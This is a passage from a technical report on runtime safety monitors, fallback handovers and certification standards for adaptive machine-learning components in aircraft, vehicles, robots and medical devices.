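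A monitor can also act needlessly while meeting its specification. On 12 May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as implausible, so it attributed the real readings to a data bus fault and reset the bus. The reset temporarily blanked the main flight displays when the pilots most needed them. Littlewood and Rushby classify the monitor's action as inappropriate but not incorrect, because the specification called for it.

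Simplex is designed to make some of these interventions. For example, the rover is designed as if its brakes were always wet, so it hands over early on a dry road. P<sub>B2</sub> doesn't limit these handovers because they aren't monitor faults. Their frequency depends on how often the adapting component drives near the edge of the region.

### Why handovers need a cap

Each handover also puts the fallback to the test. A correct design can still suffer physical failures, such as a burst tyre during an emergency stop, and Littlewood and Rushby leave hardware failures out of their model for simplicity. If there are h handovers an hour and the fallback fails on a fraction q of them, then

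failures per hour = h × q.

These are the results for a fallback that fails once in 10,000 handovers, including what they would mean for a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive an hour a day.

| Handovers per car | Failures per hour of driving | Failures across the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁷ | One in 27 years |
| One per 10 hours | 10⁻⁵ | One in 100 days |
| One per hour | 10⁻⁴ | One in 10 days |
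| 22 per hour | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | About two a day |

The last row uses the false-alarm rate calculated earlier for a lane detector that restarts its error test every 1,000 frames. Even a good fallback can't make up for such frequent false alarms.

Developers can measure h for the source version, but adaptation can then change it without limit. Suppose a component adapts so badly that it triggers a handover whenever it regains control, and the fallback keeps control for ten seconds each time. That makes 360 handovers an hour, or one failure of the fallback about every 28 hours. The safety proof does not rule this out, because it assumes the fallback always works.

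The switching logic therefore has to enforce claim 4 itself. If it allows at most N handovers in any period of T hours, the average number of failures is at most Nq per period. Keeping the failure rate below a target λ requires

N ≤ λT/q.

With a target of 10⁻⁷ failures an hour and q = 10⁻⁴, the cap is one handover per 1,000 hours, or ten per 10,000 hours. The cap holds for any component, so claim 4 becomes a claim about the counter that tracks handovers. This counter must be among the trusted parts, and restarting the car must not reset it.

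When the system reaches the cap, it has to stop adaptation and either restore the source version or leave the fallback in charge until someone has investigated. If it only stopped adaptation, the component would keep its latest weights, which may be the ones causing the handovers. The source version causes handovers too, so restoring it uses up part of the allowance. If it causes one per 2,000 hours, only five of the ten handovers allowed in 10,000 hours remain for adaptation. That rate comes from tests under the original conditions, so the system has to keep counting handovers after the restoration and stop the car if the source version also causes too many.

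A cap on handovers over a long period still allows them to cluster. If all ten handovers happened in one hour of fog, the chance of a failure in that hour would be about 10⁻³, or 10,000 times the target rate. A second cap over a shorter period would prevent this.

A cap on handovers also limits how much the component can learn from them. In Phan and colleagues' rover experiment, the network improved over 456 runs that each included a handover. At q = 10⁻⁴, the fallback would have a 4.5% chance of failing at least once in that many handovers. A cap of ten would have ended the retraining almost immediately, so this kind of learning should mostly be done in a simulator.

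### When training weakens the monitor

The difficulty of a handover can vary, because the adapting component determines which situations the monitor and fallback have to deal with. The constant q used so far ignores this effect. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) investigated it in a driving simulator.

A neural network drove the car, and a monitor without machine learning used laser measurements (LiDAR) to detect obstacles and brake. The network didn't use the LiDAR. The team saved five versions of the network during its training and ran each one through the same 2,400 scenarios, each of which ended when the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed each crash and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds. The proportion of crashes the monitor prevented is its *coverage*.

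These are the results for the second and fifth versions.

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Default | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | Second | 0.48 | 73% | 0.130 |
| Twice the pedestrians | Fifth | 0.32 | 54% | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
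| Twice the vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |
| Twice both | Second | 0.74 | 74% | 0.192 |
| Twice both | Fifth | 0.55 | 60% | 0.220 |

Training made the network drive better but made the whole car slightly more dangerous. In default traffic, crashes that the monitor could prevent fell from 0.380 to 0.165 per km, while those it couldn't prevent rose from 0.120 to 0.125. The network had learned to avoid the kind of mistake that the monitor was good at catching.

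Averaged over the four traffic levels, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per km. An assessor who had measured the coverage once and assumed it stayed the same would have predicted a drop to 0.107.

The simulated car was far from roadworthy because it crashed every few kilometres, and the monitor couldn't cause crashes of its own in the test set-up. The result also depends on which versions are compared, because the fifth was safer than the first both with and without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues offer the figures as proof that the effect exists and don't claim that it is common. But they conclude that developers can't assume it is rare when arguing that a system is safe, and that they need to reassess the whole system after every change to the learned part.

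Popov and Strigini (2010) had predicted this effect from theory in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*. In one of their examples, a program calculates the sine of a number and a checker rejects any result above 1. If a bug makes the program return only values above 1 when it fails, the checker catches every error. If an update replaces that bug with one that returns only wrong values below 1, the checker's coverage drops from 100% to zero, although the checker itself is unchanged. A checker's coverage is therefore specific to a particular program or population of programs. An update is guaranteed not to make the system worse only if it introduces no failures on inputs that the program previously handled correctly.

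The control proof does not have this problem if its premises hold, because the forward switching condition then catches every dangerous command from any component. In Popov and Strigini's terms, the monitor has no gaps where errors go undetected. Real monitors do have gaps where the plant model is wrong, and a component that learns to avoid handovers may operate in those gaps more often.

The fallback's average failure rate can change in the same way. Suppose braking fails on 1% of handovers in sharp bends and never on straight roads. If 1% of handovers happen in bends, q is 10⁻⁴. The component then learns to avoid handovers on straight roads, so all the remaining ones happen in bends and q rises to 10⁻². The cap of ten handovers per 10,000 hours now allows an average of 0.1 failures, 100 times as many as intended. To set a cap that holds for any component, developers must use q for the worst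 situations in which a handover could happen, here 10⁻². That would permit only one handover per 100,000 hours.

### Shared parts

Separate software doesn't make two channels independent if they share a sensor or a processor. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 in which two engines lost power because the tanks that fed them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The system had given control of fuel transfer to the one of its two computers that it rated as healthier, but that computer's commands never reached the pumps.

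A separate monitor checked the fuel levels, but the warning system suppressed its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers did this to avoid false alarms. The rule made the monitor's alarm depend on whether the equipment it was monitoring was working. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended always letting the monitor's alarm through.

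An adapting component could cause similar trouble through the computer it shares with other programs. Each update needs extra calculations, which can slow those programs. If heavy adaptation delayed the rover's monitor by 100 milliseconds, a rover moving at 10 m/s would travel another metre before braking. A bug in the learning software might also overwrite the fallback in memory or reset the handover counter.

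One solution is to use two computers, but a small robot may have no room or power for both. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, divide a single chip instead. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software that runs directly on the hardware, creates two virtual machines:

- The "rich" domain runs the neural networks under an operating system such as Linux, and the design treats everything in it as untrustworthy.
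- The "safe" domain handles the sensors, the actuators, the safety monitor and the fallback controller, typically under an operating system with predictable timing.

The hypervisor gives each domain its own memory and a separate part of the cache, and reserves memory bandwidth so that one domain can't deprive the other of it. The networks can send commands only through a channel between the domains. If a command arrives late, the monitor can switch to the fallback. The hypervisor can also shut down a domain that behaves abnormally and restore a trusted copy.

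Nesti and colleagues built the system for an inverted pendulum and a rover. They list fine-tuning a network on the physical system as one of its benefits, so the design suits an adapting component. They also warn that the delay between the two domains can destabilise the system unless designers allow for it.

This separation supports claim 3 for memory and timing. Both domains still share a chip, a power supply and a hypervisor, so one electrical fault could stop both, and a hypervisor bug would affect both. The sensors are in the safe domain, which protects their software, but a dirty camera would mislead both controllers if both relied on it. Separate sensors, such as the LiDAR in Terrosi and colleagues' car, help with this problem, as do independent ways of processing the measurements. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident that resulted from a poor method for removing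 spikes from sensor data, with no separate backup.

Physical influence is harder to block. An adapting controller that follows a lorry closely may hide the road ahead from the monitor's radar, even though it can't alter the monitor's software. The recoverable region has to allow for this, for example by treating any space the radar can't see as occupied.

### Whether an assessor should accept it

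For control, the case for acceptance is that verification has a fixed target. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety mechanism doesn't get harder to verify as the primary controller grows more complex, and they see run-time assurance as a near-term path to certification. With a proven region, isolated trusted parts and a cap on handovers, the developers can still make the assurance argument with p<sub>A</sub> set to 1. Unsupervised adaptation then adds no uncertainty to claims 1 to 4, because they already allow for the worst possible component.

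A 10⁻³ chance of a flawed monitor or fallback is probably too high for passenger aircraft, where the target for a catastrophic failure is about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Developers can simplify and verify the trusted parts further, or test each new version enough to claim a p<sub>A</sub> below 1. They can also choose a use in which an accident does less harm, such as a slow delivery rover on a fenced site, which doesn't need to meet the aircraft target.

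Under this argument, a component about which nobody claims anything can still be given control, because it has authority only for commands from which the fallback can still recover, and it loses that authority permanently after a few handovers. The limits on corrections described earlier restrict it further. Although the calculation assumes the worst about the component, developers still have a commercial reason to deploy a good one, since a car that keeps handing over is of little use.

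Terrosi and colleagues raise a more damaging objection, which is that every change requires a new assessment. If a car's learned component changes 30 times a second, no one can test the whole car after each change. A control system can avoid reassessment only if its monitor covers every dangerous command, and the evidence for that is only as good as the plant model. If the monitor detects only some hazards, the objection stands, and the component should change only when there is time to test the complete system.

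Changed conditions are the weakest point of the control case. Developers can design the monitor for the worst brakes on their list, but the list may be incomplete. A fixed controller has the same problem, so this is not a reason to reject adaptation in particular. It matters more here, though, because developers add adaptation when they expect conditions to change.

The same assurance case doesn't work for perception when the source model is the fallback. Setting p<sub>A</sub> to 1 leaves a source model that makes mistakes and a monitor that can miss them, and neither could plausibly be perfect. Developers can keep part of the argument by using the separate obstacle sensor and braking manoeuvre described earlier. The assurance case then covers collisions with objects that the sensor can detect, but not other failures such as a misread traffic light.

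### Assurance cases that change in service

An assurance case is usually a document that people review before deployment. A *dynamic assurance case* would also use data from operation to update the status of its claims. Zheng and colleagues would update their interface specifications with evidence collected at run time, and they list the combination of evidence and certification over a system's whole life as an open problem.

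*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) makes a similar connection. Its monitor predicts the risk that a model's output is unsafe. A high risk can lead to a fallback or restricted operation, and can also prompt the developers to consider what the problem means for the safety case. The monitor is itself learned and takes the same inputs as the model, so the two may share blind spots. *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (2022) is about automating the next step, which is to work out which parts of the argument a change affects.

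The rover can check some claims against live data. The handover counter tracks claim 4 directly. Each time the rover brakes, it can compare its deceleration with the value in the plant model. If the model assumes 5 m/s² and the rover decelerates at only 4 m/s², claim 1 no longer holds for the region in use, and the monitor has to switch to the longer stopping distance for weaker brakes. Claim 3 concerns the design of the hardware and software, so driving data can reveal a violation but can't prove that none will occur.

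An automatic update to the case is also a safety function, so it needs its own assurance. A sensible restriction is to let software withdraw permissions but extend them only with a proof. Wrongly removing a permitted condition makes the rover stop more often than it should, which carries some risk and adds to the handover count, but wrongly adding one may let the rover drive where its fallback doesn't work.

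The restriction also means that a thousand hours without a handover cannot justify raising the cap or shrinking a safety margin, because those hours came from earlier versions of the adapting component.

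## What standards and regulators accept

A developer with a finished assurance case still needs whoever approves the product to accept it. In aviation, the approver is a government authority, and the documents it uses differ in legal force. Regulations are binding, while guidance describes what the authority expects to accept. Industry standards are voluntary, but an authority can recognise one as a *means of compliance*, an accepted way to meet a regulation. Drafts have no legal force and only suggest how the rules may change.

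AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* reports that in November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted a specification from the standards body ASTM for 65 sections of Part 23, the FAA's rules for smaller aeroplanes. Manufacturers can still propose other methods. The provisions that AVweb describes cover subjects such as stalls, lightning and batteries, not run-time assurance.

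### Assurance around the component

The aviation standard closest to the design in this report is ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM wrote it with drones in mind, but it may also suit parts of crewed aircraft and ground systems. It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to the usual design-time evidence, so a developer can use a function that could not be certified under conventional software standards, provided that trusted parts around it keep the aircraft safe.

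The standard calls the untrusted part the *complex function*, which can be any mix of hardware and software that has not gone through accepted assurance practices. The other four parts must be *assured*, meaning there is enough evidence of their rigour. They map onto the rover as follows.

| Part | Task | In the rover |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function (unassured) | Normal operation | The adapting controller |
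| Input manager | Checks incoming data and passes on only what the other trusted parts can rely on | Compares radar and wheel sensors |
| Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and selects which function has authority | Compares stopping distance with the distance to the obstacle |
| Switch | Passes on one output | Connects either the controller or the brakes |
| Recovery function | Keeps the system in a safe state | The fixed braking routine |

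The input manager is the only part without a counterpart in the basic Simplex design. It can, for example, check independent measurements against a known model of how they should relate. If the radar shows a wall getting closer by 5 m every second while the wheels indicate 10 m/s, at least one sensor is wrong, or the wheels are slipping.

The input manager matters even more for perception because the trusted parts can't directly use unassured data. The adapted lane detector's output is unassured, so the monitor can't use it unchecked to locate the lane. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, several of whom had helped to revise the draft standard, described it in *ASTM F3269* while ASTM members were voting on it. They report that the group was still discussing whether the complex function's output should also pass through the input manager, which would check it without changing it, before reaching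 the monitor and the switch.

### Thresholds and coverage

The standard distinguishes the *predefined bounds*, within which the system is safe, from the *trigger threshold*, which is derived from those bounds and is where the monitor acts. For the rover, the bound is contact with the obstacle, and the threshold is the 14.3 m calculated earlier for 10 m/s on a dry road.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) defines any violation of the bounds as a failure of the run-time assurance system. The developer therefore can't excuse a crash by blaming the complex function, since the system is meant to keep that function within the bounds.

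Both limits can vary during operation, but designers must determine them in advance. A table of stopping distances for different braking conditions easily meets this requirement. A recoverable region that grows in service, like the one in Maderbacher and colleagues' racing car, meets it less easily, because its developers would have to argue that fixing the rule for adding states counts as determining the limit during design.

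*Coverage* is the part of the operating domain where both monitoring and recovery work. Nagarajan and colleagues describe how to establish it. The developer first sets out the complex function's intended range of operation, in terms such as speed or sensor range, and then checks two conditions at every point:

- There is a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and trigger a suitable recovery.
- There is a recovery function that can keep the system safe.

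Where either is missing, the developer must add what is missing or prohibit operation there.

Suppose the rover's radar detects obstacles at up to 20 m. With the delay and worst-case acceleration assumed earlier, the rover can stop within that distance from about 12 m/s on a dry road, but only from about 9.5 m/s on a wet one. At 10 m/s in the rain, the brakes and monitor still work, but the radar detects the obstacle too late for the rover to stop. That combination of speed and weather is outside coverage, so the rover must either slow down or carry a longer-range radar.

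Nagarajan and colleagues point out that the architecture also applies to functions other than control, such as an algorithm that combines sensor readings. A lane detector could therefore be a complex function in principle, but the first condition is hard to meet. A monitor can't detect all the misbehaviour that matters if it misses mistakes the detector makes with high confidence. The architecture therefore doesn't cover foggy roads where the detector might make such mistakes, unless a separate sensor can detect the consequences.

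According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the standard requires the trusted parts to meet the same assurance level that the complex function's task would otherwise require. Aviation has five such levels, from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. If the task is level A, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must be too. Level A methods are easier to apply to these parts than to the complex function because they are simple and fixed.

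A developer may still earn some credit for assurance work on the complex function. Nagarajan and colleagues take this point from a study of autopilots by Hook and others, who argued that the function need not be a complete black box. For an adapting component, the credit would have to come from evidence that stays valid after updates, such as a test that every new version must pass.

### Upgrades and functions that learn in flight

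ASTM lists rapid changes to the complex function "during and after initial certification" among the benefits of the architecture. The 2021 edition allows upgrades after certification to minimise later changes to the approval. This is possible because the evidence for certification concerns the trusted parts, which an upgrade does not change.

That wording does not give permission for continuous adaptation. "Design iterations" suggests engineers releasing a new version, and "minimise" allows for some further approval. The result from Terrosi and colleagues is also a reason for caution, because an upgrade can change how many of the complex function's errors the monitor catches.

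Two examples in the standard's appendices go further than the upgrade provision because they involve learning in flight. One is a machine-learning autopilot. Nagarajan and colleagues describe it as improving its flying while in use, with the trusted parts intervening if it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre. The pilot, as a second fallback, can disconnect the autopilot or take the controls. A software specialist at the FAA contributed the example, but that doesn't make it FAA policy.

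The other appendix covers neural-network adaptive flight control of an unmanned aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues describe what appears to be the same example, which Kannan of Nodein Autonomy contributed. A multi-layer network learns how the aircraft's actual motion differs from the model used to design the controller. Versions of this arrangement have flown on an experimental aircraft over two decades, with a human safety pilot ready to take over. The appendix treats flights within and beyond the operator's line of sight separately, presumably because a pilot who can't see the aircraft is a weaker fallback.

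Kannan's network learns from a measured error, as the F-15's networks did. Neither appendix title refers to adaptation without labels. An example in a standard shows how to arrange the parts, but it doesn't mean that an authority has approved an aircraft built that way.

A third example, a cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center, shows how the choice of fallback depends on location. Crashing a drone can be an acceptable recovery over empty land but not over a town, so if the drone leaves its permitted area, the trusted parts end the flight before it can reach a populated area.

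### What F3269 leaves to the designer

The standard specifies the parts and their relationships, but leaves open much of what the earlier sections of this report found difficult:

- The applicant and the authority decide which system the argument is about, which could be the whole aircraft or just its engine.
- The applicant sets the safety margins. A diagram of them appears in Nagarajan and colleagues' paper but not in the standard, because margins belong to the risk assessment.
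- The designer has to find a method for calculating the recoverable region, since the standard sets high-level requirements and not their implementation.
- The monitor may return control to the complex function, but the designer must prevent rapid switching.
- With several monitors, the design needs a clear order of priority, but the standard doesn't prescribe one.
- Hardware and software integration is outside the standard's scope, although an adapting component on a shared processor could delay its own monitor.

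The 2017 edition stated that repeated use of a recovery function during one mission may indicate that the complex function is not performing properly. This advice is close to the cap on handovers proposed earlier, but the new edition's scope section no longer includes it. Developers who want a cap should write a numerical limit into their own requirements.

In March 2026 ASTM's catalogue still listed the 2021 edition as active.

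### Assurance inside the component

A second aviation standard takes the opposite approach and covers how developers build and check the learned component itself. The US-based body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are jointly writing this standard for machine learning in aircraft, under the numbers ARP6983 and ED-324. The Air Current, an aviation news publication, reports that the first version will cover only frozen models trained by supervised learning.

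The standard is also late. The joint committee dates from 2019, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A companion report on reinforcement learning, the method that Neural Simplex uses, has a target of June 2027.

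The two standards require different evidence. For the lane detector, assurance inside the component would be records of the training images, the training process and the tests of the finished network. Those records describe only the source model. The first version avoids this problem by covering only frozen models. F3269 instead puts assurance around the component, in records about the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, none of which change.

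The standards could also be used together. F3269 requires an assured recovery function, so a source model can't take that role merely because it is the original. ED-324 might eventually provide a way to assure such a model, since the standard's first version covers frozen models trained on labelled images. But that assurance would apply only in conditions for which the developers had evidence. If unforeseen fog made the adaptation necessary, the source model would be operating outside those conditions when it took over.

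### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published its expectations in a series of concept papers. EASA says that Issue 02, from March 2024, "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance", but applicants can use it to prepare for certification until formal rules are available.

EASA's Issue 02 divides machine learning into supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. It mainly covers supervised learning, adds a first set of objectives for unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. Test-time adaptation doesn't fit fully into any one of these categories. The lane detector learns from labelled images before deployment and unlabelled ones afterwards, and the three definitions describe how a model learns but don't address whether it keeps learning in service.

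The categories limit how critical a component can be. At first, EASA will not accept components trained by supervised learning if they include items at level A or B, the two highest. For unsupervised learning it will accept only level D, the second lowest, because the methods for showing compliance are less mature. If EASA treated label-free updates as unsupervised learning, the lane detector could be used only for tasks where an error has little effect on safety.

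These limits also restrict the choice of fallback. Under F3269, the recovery function for a level A task must also be level A, but EASA won't yet accept a machine-learned item at that level. A source model therefore couldn't be the fallback for the most critical tasks, although a conventional controller could.

EASA also gives less credit for the surrounding architecture than F3269 does. Issue 02 rules out reducing the assurance level of items inside a machine-learning component. This seems to prevent a developer from using a separate monitor to justify a lower level for the learned part, whereas F3269 lets that part remain unassured. Issue 02 does include safety risk mitigation for cases where developers can't open the "AI black box" enough to meet every objective. A fallback could contribute to that mitigation, but it wouldn't remove the limits on criticality.

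Issue 02 calls for data to be recorded in service to support continuous checks on the system's safety and the investigation of accidents. Such recording is different from a safety monitor that can take control within a fraction of a second. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage data drift, declining performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment. It also lists configuration control as part of AI assurance. Configuration control normally means knowing exactly which version is in service, which is difficult when the weights change 30 times a second but would be easier with gated updates.

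EASA (2026) opened Proposed Issue 03 for comment in June, with a deadline of 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a human may be remote or absent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog summary of the opening chapters, the draft includes "shadow operations" for collecting real-world data and an independent system to replace human oversight. Both ideas resemble parts of the design here, though evidence from shadow operations goes out of date as a model adapts.

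EASA is also drafting rules to apply the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, a binding law in force since August 2024, to aviation. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes "detailed specifications" on AI trustworthiness. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist or work with people, and that reinforcement learning will come later. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA was moving towards these domain-specific requirements in September. EASA's conference paper from the same month still lists the specifications as a proposal, so they were not yet binding.

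### Learned and learning AI at the FAA

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes *learned* AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in use. The lane detector begins as learned AI and becomes learning AI with its first update.

The roadmap is a plan for developing policy and doesn't approve either kind. The Air Current reports that early certification efforts focus on frozen models. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* says the FAA and EASA are still developing guidance. The research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) notes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

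### Factories and road vehicles

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, grades safety functions from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. For SIL 2 and above, its 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults and against software that reconfigures itself while running. A developer who uses either must justify it. An adapting component inside a safety function would face a similar objection.

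IEC 61508 is less strict outside the safety function. A plant's ordinary control system doesn't have to meet the requirements for safety systems if independent protection handles its dangerous failures. However, the developer can't claim a rate below one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours for the control system, and needs evidence for the rate they claim. For a controller that keeps changing, a cap on handovers might provide that evidence.

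ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers functional safety and AI. It classifies uses of AI by their influence on a safety function and describes arrangements in which a non-AI supervisor keeps the system within limits. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is intended to add requirements.

For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI safety through development and operation, and calls for manufacturers to monitor models in the field and reassess them when they change. UL 4600 covers autonomous products such as driverless cars. It requires a safety case and independent assessment, and developers must show that changes in learned behaviour after deployment don't compromise safety. It doesn't prescribe a particular technology, so developers can make a Simplex-style argument, but they must provide the evidence for it.

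None of these standards is a law in itself, although a regulator or a contract can make one compulsory.

### Medical devices and changes agreed in advance

US medical device law has the most developed rules on who must approve a change. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. The FDA's power to authorise these plans is set in law, but its guidance on using them for AI is non-binding.

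According to that guidance, a plan should describe the intended changes, the protocol for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Software may make some of the changes automatically. A plan could cover the gated updates described earlier by specifying the stored images, the pass mark and what happens after a failure. Entropy minimisation after every image is much harder to cover, because each update takes effect before anyone has tested it against a pass mark.

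The FDA has separate guidance on devices that measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment automatically, such as the insulin system described earlier. It recommends defining fallback modes and the conditions for entering them. Together, the two documents cover the fallback and changes to the learned component, but neither gives general permission to learn without labels while treating a patient.

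### Whether anyone has approved such a component

None of these documents records an authority approving a safety-related component that adapts without labels while in service. Kannan's aircraft and NASA's F-15 were experimental, and their networks learned from measured errors. F3269 has the most favourable provisions, but they still depend on an authority accepting the standard for a particular aircraft.

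| Document | Status | Adaptation in service | Credit for a fallback | Approval of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269-21 | Voluntary standard | Possible inside the trusted frame; two examples learn in flight | Yes, this is the basis of the argument | The aviation authority; upgrades should need little further approval |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft in late October 2026 | No, the first version covers frozen models | Not its subject | The aviation authority |
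| EASA Issue 02 | Preliminary guidance | No specific route in its three learning categories | As risk mitigation, without lowering the learned item's assurance level | EASA |
| EASA Proposed Issue 03 and NPA 2025-07 | Drafts | No settled position | No settled position | EASA |
| FAA roadmap | Policy plan | Treats learning AI as a separate problem | No rule | FAA |
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Voluntary standard | Discouraged in safety functions from SIL 2 | Yes, if the protection is independent | The developer, with a functional safety assessment |
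| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance | No approval route | Describes supervision without AI | Sets no approval process |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Changes need reassessment | Possible as part of the safety argument | The manufacturer, under the vehicle rules that apply |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | Possible if the safety case covers it | Yes, with evidence | The developer, with independent assessment |
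| FDA change plans | Binding law with non-binding guidance | Possible within an authorised plan | Not the main subject | The FDA authorises the plan in advance |
| FDA closed-loop guidance | Non-binding guidance | No general permission | Recommends fallback modes | The FDA, unless an authorised plan covers the change |
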